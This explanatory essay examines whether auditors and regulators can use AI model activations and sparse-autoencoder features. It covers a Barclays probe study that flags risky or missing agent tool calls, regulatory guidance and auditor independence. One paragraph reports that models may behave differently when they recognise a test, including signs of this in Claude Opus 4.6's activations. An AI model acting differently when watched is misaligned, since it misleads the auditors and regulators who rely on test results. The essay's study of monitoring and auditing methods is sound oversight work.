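The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also emphasised tested performance in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It asked makers for test results, including results for relevant groups of patients, and discussed how makers should monitor performance after release.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance for banks on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It called for people independent of a model's developers to check whether the design is sound, whether the model keeps working as intended, and how its predictions compare with what later happened.

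Neither document asks for evidence from activations. Such evidence could help with the first of the bank checks, because that check concerns how the model reaches its outputs. The evidence could not replace the comparison with real outcomes.

### The Barclays monitor

Barclays researchers have tried this kind of monitoring on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using external tools. In October 2026, Mannix reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* on a research setup that flags agents about to do something risky. In the underlying paper, Tatsat and Shater study whether an agent's activations indicate that the next step needs a tool, and how risky the tool is, which is a more modest aim than the headline suggests.

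The study used public data and open models instead of Barclays' own systems. The data came from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains records of agents working through tasks, with the correct next action at each step. The researchers ran the text up to each decision through GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. They passed the averages through ready-made SAEs at six layers of GPT-OSS or four of Gemma, and trained linear probes on 200 to 2,000 of the resulting features.

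The first probe predicts whether the step needs a tool. The second places the tool in one of three risk tiers, which the researchers defined using keywords for types of tool. The low tier has 920 tools, mostly for looking things up. The medium tier has 27 that write or create something, and the high tier has 21 that do things like log in, send messages or run commands.

The table shows how often the probes were right on new steps from the same dataset. The comparison between features and raw activations is approximate because their test sets differed slightly. The last row is calculated from the mix of tiers in the feature probe's test set.

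| Prediction | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, from SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk tier, from SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk tier, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk tier, always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The feature probe scored 90.3% for risk, only slightly above the 88.8% that answering "low" every time would score. Its sensitivity to high-risk actions is more useful: for GPT-OSS, it caught 49 of 69 (71%) and placed 17 of the other 20 in the low tier.

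The tiers also have little to do with whether an agent is going rogue. Under this scheme, emailing a client is high-risk even when the agent does it exactly as instructed, while looking up a client's finances without permission is low-risk, although it may break the bank's rules. And because the tiers depend on the type of tool, ordinary software could check the tool's tier before letting each call run, without using the model's activations.

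The first probe is more promising, because software can't intercept a call that the agent never makes. If an agent should check a compliance database before telling a client that they may buy a product, but answers from memory instead, the log of tool calls will be empty. When the researchers replayed the Nemotron tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool on 343 of the steps that needed one (34.2%). The probe flagged about 258 of these omissions.

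On the test set, the probe also wrongly signalled that a tool was needed on 23% of the steps that needed none. If it did so equally often in the replay, it would have given roughly 200 false warnings alongside the 258 correct ones. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a language model reading the same text, so some of the omissions the probe caught may have been obvious from the user's request.

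The researchers also tested the probes on a different collection of agent tasks, without retraining them. The feature probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed on about 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. For risk, its accuracy fell to 47% and 44%. In one trading task, the agent had to place an order, look up its details, cancel it, check the account and create a support ticket. The probe rated all five steps high-risk, but only placing the order was high-risk under the researchers' own scheme.

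### What the bank gains from the labels

Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that raw activations predicted more accurately than the SAE on the Nemotron data. They keep the SAE because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning, which they consider valuable when staff have to review or investigate a decision. In Gemma, the leading risk features had labels about passwords and logging in, which fits a scheme that counts authentication as high-risk. In GPT-OSS, one of the leading features was labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", from which a compliance officer would learn very little.

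The researchers also tested whether the leading features affected the monitor's verdicts. Removing the top ten from the GPT-OSS probe's input changed its verdict on 4 of 10 steps, while removing random features had almost no effect. The paper presents this as evidence about the monitor, not about what causes the agent to call a tool. Tracing a warning to particular features therefore may not explain the agent's decision.

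For a bank, the raw probe would be a more accurate alarm, but features would help explain its warnings. On the Nemotron data, using features instead of the raw probe led to 65 to 96 more errors per 1,000 decisions about whether a tool was needed. I think it would be better to run the raw probe as the alarm and then use the features to investigate warnings.

### Should auditors be able to look inside?

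Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send questions and read replies will miss too much. With access to the model's internals, auditors can search more efficiently for prompts that make it misbehave, fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities, and study how it works. They also recommend giving auditors information about training and deployment, such as the developer's data, documentation and internal test results.

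This is a strong argument for access, but most of these benefits don't depend on labelled features. An auditor could use the weights, the numbers that define the trained model, to search for dangerous prompts without training an SAE.

The argument for testing behaviour is that the rules concern what a model does. A wrong dose can harm a patient, and a refusal can harm an applicant. If a model's activations differ by race but its decisions don't, as the Bank of England researchers first found with mortgages, the difference in activations is a weak basis for a discrimination claim.

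Behavioural tests also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to find signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 that didn't appear in its written reasoning. Activations can therefore help a regulator decide how far to trust a good test result, even if the rule only covers behaviour.

The AI Act allows access to a model's internals only as a last resort. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, this body starts with the documentation and may examine the training and test data. It can then ask for more tests or run its own. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. The European Union's new list of categories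 for these bodies includes regulated products and biometric systems, but not hiring or credit, where providers generally assess themselves.

### Who controls the model and the dictionary?

Outsiders usually cannot audit the activations of a closed model. If the clinic rents a chatbot from a company that keeps the weights private, it receives only text, and features from another model run on that text cannot replace the chatbot's own.

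The company could instead run the auditor's texts itself and return the activations. The auditor would then need some assurance that the activations came from the model patients use. One check is to turn off random sampling, send the same questions to the public service and the audited copy, and compare the replies, which should nearly always match if the models are the same.

This arrangement is better suited to probes than to SAEs. An activation of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Training an SAE on 500 million tokens would take about 4 terabytes of activations for a single layer. Training a probe on one activation from each of 4,000 examples would take about 33 megabytes.

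If the auditor relies on the company's dictionary instead, the company decides which features it includes and how they are labeled. Even a sensible safety policy can leave gaps, as happened when Goodfire removed features from its public dictionaries. The auditor should at least test the dictionary on bad answers that the company hasn't seen.

Independence also depends on who employs the auditor. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Its access to the model will also depend on what the company agrees to provide, unless the standards specify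 that access.

Developers do much of the most detailed work on their own models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of its own models also meet a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Publishing the findings is useful, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the weights.

Even a repeatable audit applies to only one version of the model. The Barclays researchers warn that a feature's identity may change between versions of a model or SAE. Under Annex VII, the notified body must assess any change that could affect a system's compliance. A provider that relied on a feature report would therefore have to retest the features and their labels after an update.

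### Auditing the interpretability work

A regulator also needs a way to judge whether a claim about features is sound. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that researchers have no agreed procedure for this. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both explanations were partly right, but that the two studies' methods made it impossible to compare them directly.

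Three remedies have been proposed. The first is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and revise them at any time. The second is a set of guidelines that experts develop from what works on the platform. The third is a system that records which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

Their paper already includes some general guidelines. The table applies four of them to the Barclays study.

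| Guideline | The Barclays study |
|---|---|
| Test on new and altered data | Tested on a second collection of tasks, where the risk probe did badly |
| Use full or random samples and report failures | Reported full test sets and the better results from raw activations |
| Compare with a meaningless baseline | Removed random features, but did not test a randomised model |
| Change the model to test for causes | Changed only the monitor's input, on 10 steps per model |

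The study is fairly careful by these standards, but it doesn't establish that the monitor would satisfy a bank regulator. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. For SAE features, they recommend checking how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. The clinic's report left out this miss rate.

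Recording what each claim depends on would be especially useful to a regulator. The clinic's claim that its chatbot never recommends doses might depend on a feature's label, a test on 50 planted answers and a doctor's reading of 300 others. If someone later found that the feature doesn't activate on Spanish text, the regulator could look up which claims depend on it and ask those clinics to recheck their Spanish answers.
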